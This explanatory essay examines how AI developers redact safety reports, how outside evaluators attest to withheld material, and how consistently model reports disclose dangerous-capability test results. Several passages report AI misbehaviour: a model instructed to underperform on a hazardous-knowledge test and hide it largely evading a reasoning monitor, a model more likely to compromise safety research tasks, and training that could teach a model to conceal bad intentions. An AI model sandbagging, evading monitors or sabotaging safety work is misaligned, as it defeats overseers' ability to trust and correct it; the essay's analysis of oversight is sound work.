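University reviewers who approve a research plan in advance know which questions the team will withhold and who will keep them, while readers of the finished report see only that something was left out, perhaps with a brief explanation.

A developer might report that its model scored 5% on stage E of making agent X, but remove most of the paragraph about how it ran the test, citing "public safety". The missing text might describe a laboratory technique that would help an attacker. Or it might show that the testers gave the model one attempt and no tools, in which case the 5% means very little, or that the model scored 60% in a second run. The public couldn't tell these cases apart, and an honest developer can't prove that it had a good reason without publishing the passage.

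### Marking a redaction and giving a reason

A developer can at least mark and explain each redaction. In the model example from McCaslin and colleagues, the developer also states that the sample question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty and has a typical level of technical detail for the test. This helps readers judge whether the question is unusually easy, as long as the developer's figure is right.

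The short labels developers use to explain redactions can be slightly wrong. In early 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR read the full version of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk (the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute to a catastrophe). According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic labelled four of its five redactions "intellectual property protection", but one of those passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. Anthropic attributed the fifth redaction to public safety, and METR thought the label should also have mentioned the company's operational security. Readers of the public version could not have found these small errors.

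A redaction label also can't show how much the removed passage matters. A developer might truthfully apply the label "trade secret" to a minor technical setting or to the main reason to doubt a test result.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, allows developers to redact the safety documents it requires them to publish, but only where necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

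Keeping the full text makes a false label riskier for the developer, because an investigator could later compare it with the published version. But the law doesn't require anyone independent to make that comparison before publication. Large developers also report their risk assessments as summaries under the law, and a company can leave a detail out of a summary without redacting it.

In its own policy, Anthropic names four grounds for redaction and says there may be others. California's law allows only the grounds it lists, so in a document that the law requires, Anthropic would have to fit any further reason into one of the state's categories.

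The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have given officials more access. A developer could have redacted its published safety protocol to protect public safety, trade secrets, privacy or legally controlled information, but the attorney general could have asked to see the protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. The developer would also have had to keep an unredacted copy while it offered the model and for five years afterwards. Lawmakers later amended the act to follow California's law much more closely.

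The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it agree to give their full model reports to the European Commission's AI Office and to publish summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks. They may leave out of the summaries anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office can therefore compare the public summary with the full report, which ordinary readers can't do. The public benefits only indirectly unless the office announces what it found.

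All these rules let companies protect commercial secrets as well as dangerous information.

### Saying whether the missing material matters

An evaluator can go further than a label by stating whether the missing material affects its conclusions. SecureBio does this as part of its commitments under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which SecureBio belongs to and helped develop the standard with. It groups its commitments into five areas:

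- getting enough access to the model and enough resources to test it
- minimising conflicts of interest
- keeping control of the analysis
- describing methods and results openly
- protecting sensitive information.

When SecureBio redacts something, it states whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. This statement is most useful alongside its rule that developers can't remove unfavourable findings. If a developer could remove a bad score, SecureBio could honestly state that the redaction mattered, but readers still couldn't identify the problem.

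The other areas help readers interpret the statement. SecureBio discloses which versions of the model it could use, and says publicly if it thinks its access was inadequate. Without these disclosures, it could truthfully report that no redaction affected its conclusions even if the developer had never shown it the relevant evidence. When it can publish its results, it releases its own report or statement alongside the company's so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

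METR has used a similar statement for four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states at the top that, except where noted, no participating company redacted additional information that was important to the report's conclusions. A reader who trusts METR can therefore assume that no unmentioned redaction explains the findings.

Whether a redaction matters depends on which conclusion the evaluator has in mind. The missing paragraph about stage E may make no difference to the conclusion that the model poses a low risk overall, because the evaluators have other evidence, but it could be decisive for the conclusion that the model can't help with stage E. An evaluator who makes one statement for the whole report can easily hide this difference by choosing a broad conclusion. A separate statement for each main claim would be more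 useful and would add only a few sentences.

It also helps if evaluators list the kinds of material they removed. In a LessWrong comment, METR employee Lucas Sato did this for a report done with OpenAI. The removed material included details of a questionnaire for the company, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato wrote that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions or tone. He thought OpenAI's review was reasonable for a report that METR did not intend as robust formal oversight, so his defence would not automatically apply to one that a regulator relied on.

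A developer could make the same kind of statement about its own redactions, but it would have a reason to say that nothing important was missing, so the statement is much more credible when someone else makes it.

### How attestation works

McCaslin and colleagues propose a way to get that outside opinion when a detail is too dangerous to publish:

1. The developer leaves the detail out of the public model report.
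2. It gives the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI institute.
3. The independent party writes an attestation about what it received.
4. The developer confirms in the report that it shared this specific information and prints the attestation.

A developer that uses an attestation in place of a hazardous detail loses no marks under the *STREAM* standard for leaving the detail out. McCaslin and colleagues identify the requirements most likely to involve hazardous information, but a developer may use an attestation wherever it reasonably believes that publication would be against the public interest.

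The standard leaves the content of the attestation open, requiring only that it be relevant to the missing information. It also measures how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test was. Under a generous reading, an institute could confirm that it had received a full description of the grading process without mentioning that the process was poor. Readers who want to know whether to believe a score need the institute to assess the quality of the test as well.

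To check a developer's redactions, an independent party has to compare the full and public versions of the report, because otherwise it can't confirm that the developer marked every cut. It also needs the questions, the grading rubric and a selection of transcripts. It should ask about test runs that the developer left out, since the report may describe only the run that went well. And it has to be able to question the people who ran the test.

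The independent reviewer, not the developer, should choose which items to read. If ten of the 100 questions in the earlier test are faulty, a reviewer who reads 20 at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. A developer choosing the 20 could take them all from the 90 good questions. Sampling each stage separately can improve the reviewer's odds. If all ten faulty questions are about stage E, reading four random questions from each of the five stages gives about a 96% chance of finding one. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises a faulty question on reading it, which may require a virologist if the questions are about virology.

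The reviewer then has to be free to disagree in public. A useful attestation for the stage E example might read:

> We read all 100 questions, the rubric and 40 transcripts that we chose at random. We agree that 90 of the questions would be hazardous to publish, but think the other ten could be public. Several questions about one stage are ambiguous, so we put less weight on the lowest score. The developer did not show us its earlier test runs.

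Nobody could use this statement to make agent X, but a reader would learn from it that the developer had withheld too much, that the developer's most reassuring number was weak, and that nobody had checked for other runs. If the developer could delete the statement's last two sentences, the attestation would make the report look more reliable than it was.

### METR's first review of Anthropic's redactions

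In 2025, Anthropic arranged one of the most detailed public checks of this kind. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the company's deployed models as practice for possible future obligations under its safety policy. Anthropic released it with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

METR saw the report with and without redactions, a draft of the internal review, sample data from earlier tests, and internal evidence on how capable the model was. Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on four points:

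- the general nature and extent of the redactions
- whether it agreed with the stated reasons
- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency
- whether any redaction was relevant to METR's disagreements with the report.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was favourable about the redactions, which were fairly small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filtered its training data and trained its models, how its models differed from one generation to the next, and the status of internal research. Anthropic cited misuse risk and commercial sensitivity, and METR agreed that these reasons applied to the hidden material. METR thought publishing the material would have done little for transparency or safety, or even made things worse. It also confirmed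 that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, which gave readers some assurance that the rest of the text was intact.

Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and that the report's conclusions also applied to Opus 4.1, but it had redacted some of the evidence for both claims. At METR's suggestion, the company added a description of what it had shared, including an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that accounts for better methods. METR said that these were the only redactions whose content mattered to its assessment, so readers know where they have to rely on METR's judgment.

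Even METR had to take some of this on trust, because it could not directly verify the effective compute estimates. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about how the company had trained and tested the model, then sought interviews with employees who had not seen the company's answers. By publication it had interviewed only one, though it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR could publish its questions but not Anthropic's answers.

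The questions improved the report. One was about whether Anthropic had rewarded or penalised the model for its written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide bad intentions. Anthropic first indicated that the amount of such training was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A reviewer who checked only the wording of the redactions would have missed this, because the original draft did not disclose it.

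### Later reviews and undisclosed details

METR's March 2026 review of the Opus 4.6 report was slightly more critical of the redactions. METR thought publishing any of the five passages in full would have some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. But it thought the company could safely have published some information from one of them. METR did not describe that information, so readers can't tell how much they were missing.

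The review also shows that a check on redactions can miss information that was never in the report. METR asked about more than two dozen points in the report, and Anthropic answered in private messages. METR did not assess whether each of those answers should have been included. In one answer, Anthropic said that an automated scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. It added that staff had done a basic check and that the unscanned tasks did not seem more worrying than the rest. Anthropic had never put this failure in the report, so there was no redaction to check. The public knows about it because METR included it in its own review.

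METR has also shown that a reviewer can publicly criticise a company after receiving confidential information from it. In May 2026, it concluded that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from models automating research was very low (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on an employee survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to one question as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

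METR published two versions of this review, one of the report it first received and one that accounted for Anthropic's planned corrections. It recommended the first. Publishing both is a good practice for attestations too, because if the public sees only a reviewer's opinion of the corrected report, it may never learn that the original contained a mistake.

These cases are encouraging, but the secrets in them were unlike a correct answer about agent X. METR was examining whether AI systems might cause harm by acting on their own, and the pilot report explicitly excluded help with biological weapons from its scope. Most of the hidden material was commercially sensitive. METR's experience is therefore better evidence of whether a company will let outsiders criticise its reasoning than of whether an outsider can judge which biological details are hazardous.

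### When the company redacts the reviewer

A reviewer who has seen confidential material usually has to let the company read the review before publication. The terms of METR's reviews of Anthropic have varied.

| METR's review | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over METR's text | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers and calls with staff | Review before publication under a confidentiality agreement | Nothing |
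| March 2026 | Unredacted report, a draft internal review and written answers | Could redact or veto | METR reworded one minor point to reveal less |
| October 2026 | The internal Risk Report only | Could redact or veto | No redactions, but some small changes after feedback |
| November 2026 | Private Risk Report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted a lot |

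A veto threatens independence more than a right to redact does, because the public may not know that a vetoed review existed, whereas a reviewer can at least report that a paragraph has been redacted. In March 2026 Anthropic reduced this danger by letting METR say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report. METR said then that in future it wanted companies to have only the right to redact. But *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic still had a veto over the October review. The reviewers had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and they expected different terms in future.

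In its November assessment, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, using internal data and interviews with staff. According to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR acknowledged that the redactions covered some of the key findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk. Thezvi noted that the missing material included the analysis of what might slow progress.

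Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made it harder for others to check METR's work, but argued that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the dangers that worried METR.

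This could well be true. It is also a convenient argument for a company, because the same redaction protects the public and keeps the company's lead over competitors. McCandlish did not say whether Anthropic would have published the material if only one of those reasons had applied. A reviewer with access could help by identifying which redactions it would support on safety grounds alone.

METR published an uncomfortable conclusion despite Anthropic's redactions. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Readers could see that conclusion and METR's warning about the missing evidence, but they could not check the evidence themselves. If METR had misread the data, only people with access to the redacted material could show it.

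### Too few qualified reviewers

Few people understand both AI and biological weapons, which limits who can write an attestation about agent X. Under the EU's code, a company that searches early and still can't find a qualified outside evaluator may go ahead without one, provided it accounts for the extra uncertainty.

Staff of METR and SecureBio helped write the *STREAM* standard, which recommends attestations that either organisation could be asked to supply. They know from experience what a reviewer needs, and their involvement doesn't make the proposal wrong. But if a small group writes the standards and performs the checks, its members may all miss the same problems.

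The best-known evaluators may have less trouble raising money than finding qualified reviewers. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Finding people with the right expertise takes longer, and they may also need a security clearance. Dividing the work is a partial solution. For example, a statistician could check the scores without seeing any hazardous answers, and a biologist could read the questions and rubric without needing to know how the model works.

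Adding reviewers also increases the risk of a leak. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and that someone had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information in either incident. For the most hazardous material, the reviewer could read the file on the developer's premises and take away only notes that both sides have checked. This would avoid creating a second copy that could be stolen, though the developer would know which passages the reviewer had studied.

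### Depending on the developer for access

In most of these arrangements, the developer decides whether to invite a reviewer, which one to choose and how much to show them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also leaves room for discretion by recommending third-party assessments "where appropriate", and it describes them as a complement to a company's internal work. A company with a weak test could decide that an outside check was not appropriate, or choose a reviewer with a reputation for being agreeable.

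Anthropic gave METR more access in the months after METR's critical review in May, which is some evidence that a reviewer can criticise a company and still be invited back. But that is one company and one reviewer, and a lesser-known reviewer might risk more by criticising a company.

A firm rule about when an outside review must happen would reduce this dependence. But Anthropic's rule depends on whether a model has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and on how much the redactions hide. Anthropic sets that threshold and makes the initial judgment on both questions. Its August 2026 Risk Report lists a new definition of the threshold among the changes to its policy, along with changes to the rules on redaction and review. METR's finding in November suggests that an informed outsider can disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold.

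A simpler trigger for outside review would be any redaction that affects a main conclusion, whatever the model's abilities. The reviewer could decide whether a redaction qualified. A regulator with a legal right to the full report, as under the EU's arrangement, would depend even less on an invitation. But regulators have their own reasons for secrecy, and the public would learn a regulator's opinion only if the regulator published it.

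### Attestations that nobody can check

The easiest attestation to obtain would be a sentence such as "We have reviewed the withheld material and consider the redactions appropriate." A reader can't tell from this whether the reviewer spent a month or an afternoon on the file. The statement would also be hard to disprove, because "appropriate" could mean that the withheld material was dangerous, that it was valuable to the company, or that the company had followed its own rules.

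A reviewer can make the statement easier to test by including facts that others could confirm later, such as how many passages the developer removed, how many the reviewer read in full, which conclusions depended on those passages, how long the work took, and what the developer refused to show. METR gave several of these details in its reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports. It stated that there were five redactions and gave its opinion of the labels, so a second reviewer with the same access could check whether METR had been careless.

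The second reviewer would need to see the same file as the first. A developer could show one version to a government institute and another to an investigator two years later, or lose track of which draft was final. The hash commitments that Anthropic uses for software flaws would help. The first reviewer could publish a hash of the file it had read, and anyone who received the file later could check that it hadn't been changed. A five-year storage requirement, like California's, would give investigators time to make that check.

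But a detailed attestation can itself create a hazard. If a reviewer writes that six of the 20 questions about stage E were faulty, an attacker learns that the model may be better at stage E than its 5% score implies. The reviewer could instead write that six of the 100 questions were faulty and made one score too low, and name the stage only to the regulator. The public would then know not to rely on the lowest score.

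## How consistent the decisions have been

Outside reviewers need a developer's permission to read withheld material, but anyone can compare published reports to see whether developers leave out the same kinds of detail for the same reasons.

### Signs of a principled practice

An evaluator that follows a principle gives a reason for each omission and treats similar details alike. If one developer publishes the average score of human experts on a virology test, a second developer can hardly call that average too dangerous to repeat, and the first developer should explain why if it omits the average from next year's report.

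The rule is hardest to follow when the result is embarrassing. A developer that publishes the experts' score when its model does worse than them should also publish it when the model does better.

Reports can reasonably differ in what they leave out, because some results are more hazardous than others. Developers could also be consistent and still publish too little. Comparing reports on the same test is most informative, because the test's questions are equally dangerous whoever runs it.

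### Three model reports from spring 2025

Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti compared model reports from three AI companies in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, published in October 2025. They used the STREAM reporting standard, which all three had helped write, to assess OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

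They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published no report on their leading model, or too little about chemical and biological tests to compare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) shows how much the level of detail varied that July. It rates one developer's as moderate and lists another as giving minimal details and no quantitative results.

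For most tests, two analysts separately judged whether the report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. Because time was short, only one analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini report. All three authors then discussed every judgment and settled the few remaining disagreements by majority vote. They sent their conclusions to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finishing the paper. They also followed STREAM's rule of accepting an attestation in place of a sensitive detail.

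For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report gave the minimum information about at least one test, and for eight of those 16, at least one report gave everything the standard asks for. No report gave the minimum for any of the other seven criteria, which included printing a sample question, fully describing the elicitation methods and stating which results would have led to a different conclusion.

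The reports did much less well on any single test:

| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly met | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Errors in laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| o3 | Long-form biological risk questions | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 | 26% |

A report that combined the best practices of all three would have partly met 16 criteria, so each company could have improved its own report just by including the kinds of information a competitor had already published.

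The paper lists 28 criteria in the standard but 23 in the results, without explaining the difference. The likely reason is that some criteria are alternatives. STREAM has three criteria for tests that people grade and three for tests that an AI model grades. It also has three for tests with a human baseline, meaning a score from people who took the same test, and two for tests without one. Counting only one set of grading criteria removes three from the total, and counting only the larger set of baseline criteria removes two, which leaves 23. This would also explain the smaller totals in the table. A multiple-choice test with an answer key needs no grader, so three more criteria drop out, and a test without a human baseline has one fewer.

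These counts are a rough measure. They treat omitting a sample question the same as omitting the number of questions, and STREAM gives no credit for information that appears only in another document, such as the paper that introduced the test. The developers could not have followed STREAM, because it came out after all three reports. Reed and colleagues accept that others might reasonably disagree with some of their judgments.

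### How a test format hid an improvement

All three reports included a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, but they left out different details. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its results but no expert scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

OpenAI's choice of format had a larger effect. It asked o3 to pick one correct answer from several. SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model has to select all the correct statements and no others. With five statements, a random guess has a 20% chance of being right in the easier format and about a 3% chance in the harder one, where there are 31 possible combinations of at least one correct statement.

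In OpenAI's report, o3 and the earlier model o1 both scored 59%, which suggested that OpenAI's models had not improved at virology. When SecureBio tested them in the recommended format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's easier format may no longer distinguish between strong models. But OpenAI also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole discrepancy.

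A reader who relied on the first pair of scores could have concluded that the new model was no better than the old one and that a new safeguard was therefore unnecessary. OpenAI stated which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. But OpenAI could have warned readers that the format was relatively easy. It gave a clear explanation of this kind for ProtocolQA, which it had changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions.

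The missing expert scores in the Gemini report also affected how alarming the results looked. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, so readers could see that it was improving but not how good it was. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published papers and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison favours the model because the experts had answered the harder format. Even so, readers would judge the risk quite differently if they were told that the model did about as well as experts, rather than only that it did better than the last Gemini.

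### Which omissions could be explained by danger

| Missing detail | Could publishing it be dangerous? | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Sample question | Yes, but the developer can redact the dangerous parts | Contamination |
| Full elicitation methods | Yes, some could help a misuser | Commercial value |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | Rarely | Difficulty of setting a rule in advance |
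| Expert scores | Hardly, and many are already public | Lack of time, oversight or an unwelcome comparison |
| Confidence intervals | No | Lack of time or oversight |
| Warning about an easier test format | No | Oversight or an unwelcome comparison |

The developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, had taken a similar position in March 2025. It asked for one redacted example question per benchmark. It also wanted reports to state how well any human participants in a test did, since this "likely would not exacerbate risks".

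OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published their reports after the Forum gave this advice, and none printed an example question. The Forum had called its recommendations general rather than absolute, so the companies did not break a promise. OpenAI's report came out only 29 days later and may have been nearly finished by the time the advice appeared, but Google DeepMind had more than three months to take it into account.

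OpenAI also departed from its earlier practice, because it had printed a sample task in its 2024 biology study. Reed and colleagues could only suggest reasons for omissions like this, such as security concerns or developers not thinking the details were important.

### Whether the reports supported their conclusions

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, made a more basic complaint about the same companies. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, he argues that developers publish results that look strong and then declare the model safe without explaining how the results support that conclusion.

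OpenAI concluded that o3 was close to being able to help novices create known biological threats but could not yet do so. Yet o3 matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI noted that the fourth was becoming too easy to be informative. It did not explain why these scores ruled out a dangerous capability. Readers could not tell whether Google DeepMind thought Gemini 2.5 Pro was weaker than an expert or would be safe even if it were stronger. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests its conclusion depended on.

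Reports on hacking tests had the same problem as those on biology. OpenAI said its models could not do well enough on professional-level hacking challenges to be dangerous. Its Deep Research product solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not specify what score would have been high enough. On another set of three hacking tests, Anthropic reported only that Claude Opus 4 had generally done better than an earlier model, which had passed two.

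Stein-Perlman also found that Anthropic dropped a warning between reports without explaining why. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that a set of biology questions had become too easy to be used to rule out dangerous capabilities. In the Claude 4 report, it used the questions again and noted that its models were below the threshold, but did not repeat the warning.

His other main complaint was that companies did too little to draw out their models' best performance and published too little for outsiders to judge the effect. The examples show how large it can be:

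- Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72.
- Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, and on one set the model's score rose from 5% to 100%.
- Anthropic measured Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 on part of an AI research test, while METR had measured the same model at 0.51. Anthropic warned that the scores were not directly comparable but did not explain why.

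Stein-Perlman acknowledges that too little is public for a systematic study, so he picked these examples because they were bad. They are good evidence that a published score can be far too low, but they don't show how often this happens.

### Replies on the developers' behalf

A defender of these omissions could point to time pressure. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers often write model reports on tight commercial schedules, and that several teams may be working on the tests at once. These conditions make mistakes more likely and could easily explain a missing confidence interval. They are a less persuasive excuse when the same gap appears in report after report, because a company can reuse an explanation once someone has written it. Many of the STREAM criteria also take only a few sentences to meet, and a company without time to write them may not have had much time to think about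 the results.

Contamination is a good reason to keep most of a test private, but publishing one question out of hundreds does little harm, and the developer can exclude that question from future scores. Contamination also can't explain why a company leaves out an expert score.

Some of the missing material, such as detailed elicitation methods and correct answers about agent X, is dangerous, which is a strong argument against publishing complete transcripts. But Stein-Perlman mostly wanted companies to explain how they interpreted their results and what would change their minds. A company could write "we would treat the model as dangerous if it beat most experts on three of these four tests" without revealing anything about the questions.

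The best reply to that request is that no simple rule could capture a complicated judgment. A model may score well on written questions and still be unable to guide a beginner through laboratory work, so a reassuring conclusion can be right despite a high score. Evaluators may also learn something unexpected from the tests. Reed and colleagues accept this, and suggest that developers publish a set of results that would indicate a higher risk, without binding themselves to act on it. That would address most of Stein-Perlman's complaint with little downside.

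### What two reports from 2026 disclose

Nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for the 2026 reports. The comparison here is informal and covers what OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5 disclose about some of their main biology tests. It does not apply all of STREAM's criteria.

| Detail | Spring 2025 reports | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
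| Expert score on the virology test | In two of the three | Yes | Yes |
| Score that would be a warning sign | Anthropic gave thresholds for many tests | Yes | Yes |
| Sample question | None | None for the virology or laboratory-procedure test | None for the three tests on known biological threats |
| Elicitation methods | No full account | General description | Detailed for two biological design tasks |

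OpenAI now uses SecureBio's recommended format for the virology test. It reports that 36 experts averaged 22.1%, and it treats 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, as a warning sign. Astra scored 55.78%. These figures let readers compare the model with experts and see how far it is above OpenAI's threshold.

Anthropic uses the same test and group of experts as OpenAI, but sets its threshold at the experts' average score, 22.1%. A model that scored 27% would exceed Anthropic's threshold and fall short of OpenAI's, though the latest models are far above both. The companies also calculate their scores differently. Anthropic reports the best result from several versions of Claude Opus 5, which was 59%. OpenAI gives a second score for Astra, 63.11%, that counts refusals as correct answers, because a user who got past the refusals might have received the right answer.

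How a company counts refusals can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, below the threshold of 80%. Counting refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct raises its score to 90%. OpenAI published both scores, and neither would help anyone misuse the model.

Readers can also use the number of questions to estimate a margin of error. Astra scored 45.37% on 108 questions about laboratory procedures when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 36% to 55%, which just includes the threshold of 54%. This was the only one of four tests on which OpenAI placed Astra below the threshold, and the interval suggests that Astra was less clearly below it than the score alone implies.

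OpenAI also explains how its scores led to its conclusion much more fully than it did in the o3 report. It says it tests laboratory skills because it thinks a lack of them is one of the main things stopping novices. Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four tests, so OpenAI treated it as High capability as a precaution, and noted that further laboratory studies with people might change this conclusion.

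### How Anthropic explained a borderline judgment

Stein-Perlman's question applied directly to Claude Opus 5, which did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on automated biology tests. Anthropic still judged Opus 5 less capable overall and below the threshold for helping to create novel weapons, explaining that the model tends to get stuck checking its own work.

Anthropic supported this with a small experiment in which models had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and carry out a protein-design project. The goal was 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein and ignore a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 produced all 30. An early version of Opus 5 produced 17 in one run and gave up on part of the goal. It produced none in another run.

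This is a real explanation that uses a harmless project as its example. It also shows the limits of publishing a threshold for each test. Opus 5 exceeded at least one of Anthropic's thresholds on both biological design tasks, so a reader with only those thresholds might have expected the opposite conclusion. Anthropic based its conclusion partly on three runs of a different experiment, which it acknowledged it had not carried out at scale.

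The design tasks are among the best-described tests in either report. For one of them, Anthropic states that each model had two hours, a million tokens (short chunks of text that a model reads and writes) and eight attempts. It also says that 57 people had done the same task. Anthropic began using two new measures because they distinguished better between recent models, but it kept the old ones for its thresholds to keep results comparable with earlier reports.

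Anthropic gives fewer details about its tests on known biological threats. It refers readers to earlier system cards for full descriptions, which avoids repetition but means they have to search several long documents. Anthropic may be more cautious about these tests because they are closer to real weapons, whereas the viruses in one of the design tasks do not cause disease. It may also have had more to explain about the newer tasks.

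Anthropic also explained why it did not run trials with human participants for Opus 5. It said the model was no more capable than Mythos 5 and the trials were unlikely to change the risk assessment. Anthropic warns that once the necessary safeguards are in place, it may give less detail about whether a model has crossed a threshold, which is a form of results-dependent disclosure.

### Differences across the industry

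Reporting by other companies is still much weaker. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence available by 3 June. On risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. The other four companies failed. The experts found that Google DeepMind's model reports break down results in slightly less detail than Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The grades cover testing quality as well as reporting, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from withheld information.

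The experts also found that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models assessed, and that almost none had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. Better reporting of scores on written questions can't make up for the missing trials.

Even a leading developer does not always publish a safety report for each version of a model. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a 2026 post, says that OpenAI published none for GPT-5.4 Pro. The post argues that the model was probably the best in the world in several areas and would likely lead on SecureBio's virology test too. OpenAI had published some of the model's scores on general ability, including 89.3% on BrowseComp. Readers could not tell whether OpenAI had skipped dangerous capability tests on this version or had run them and kept the results private.

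A company can also disclose less over time. Simula compared Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four of the company's earlier reports and found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination. Anthropic still disclosed more on the subject than OpenAI or Google did in the reports Simula reviewed.

### Embarrassing results

The 2026 reports contain some results that make their developers look bad. Near the beginning of its Astra report, OpenAI says that Astra's written reasoning has become harder to monitor than its predecessor's. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge and hide it. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of those from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that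 did this covertly, which casts some doubt on the company's other tests.

Where a company puts a bad result in its report also matters. In the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 report, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula complained that Anthropic had disclosed this and other declines in safety quietly, beneath a reassuring headline, and found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Both companies published these results, but someone who read only the summary could have been misled.

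These examples show that companies sometimes publish embarrassing results, but not how often they leave such results out. To work that out, outsiders would need the full list of tests a company ran.

### Government institutes

Institute reports are harder to compare because they often cover different subjects. The UK institute's contribution to the Astra report, for example, is about monitoring the model's reasoning rather than weapons. The institute found that Astra followed instructions about what to include in its written reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

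The institute also says that it could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, that it had little time, and that contamination might have inflated one of its estimates. It makes no claim about how easy the model is to monitor overall. This is much more informative than its microbiology results from February 2024. But an account of how a model reasons about mathematics problems would not help someone make a weapon, so the institute may have published more because the subject was safer.
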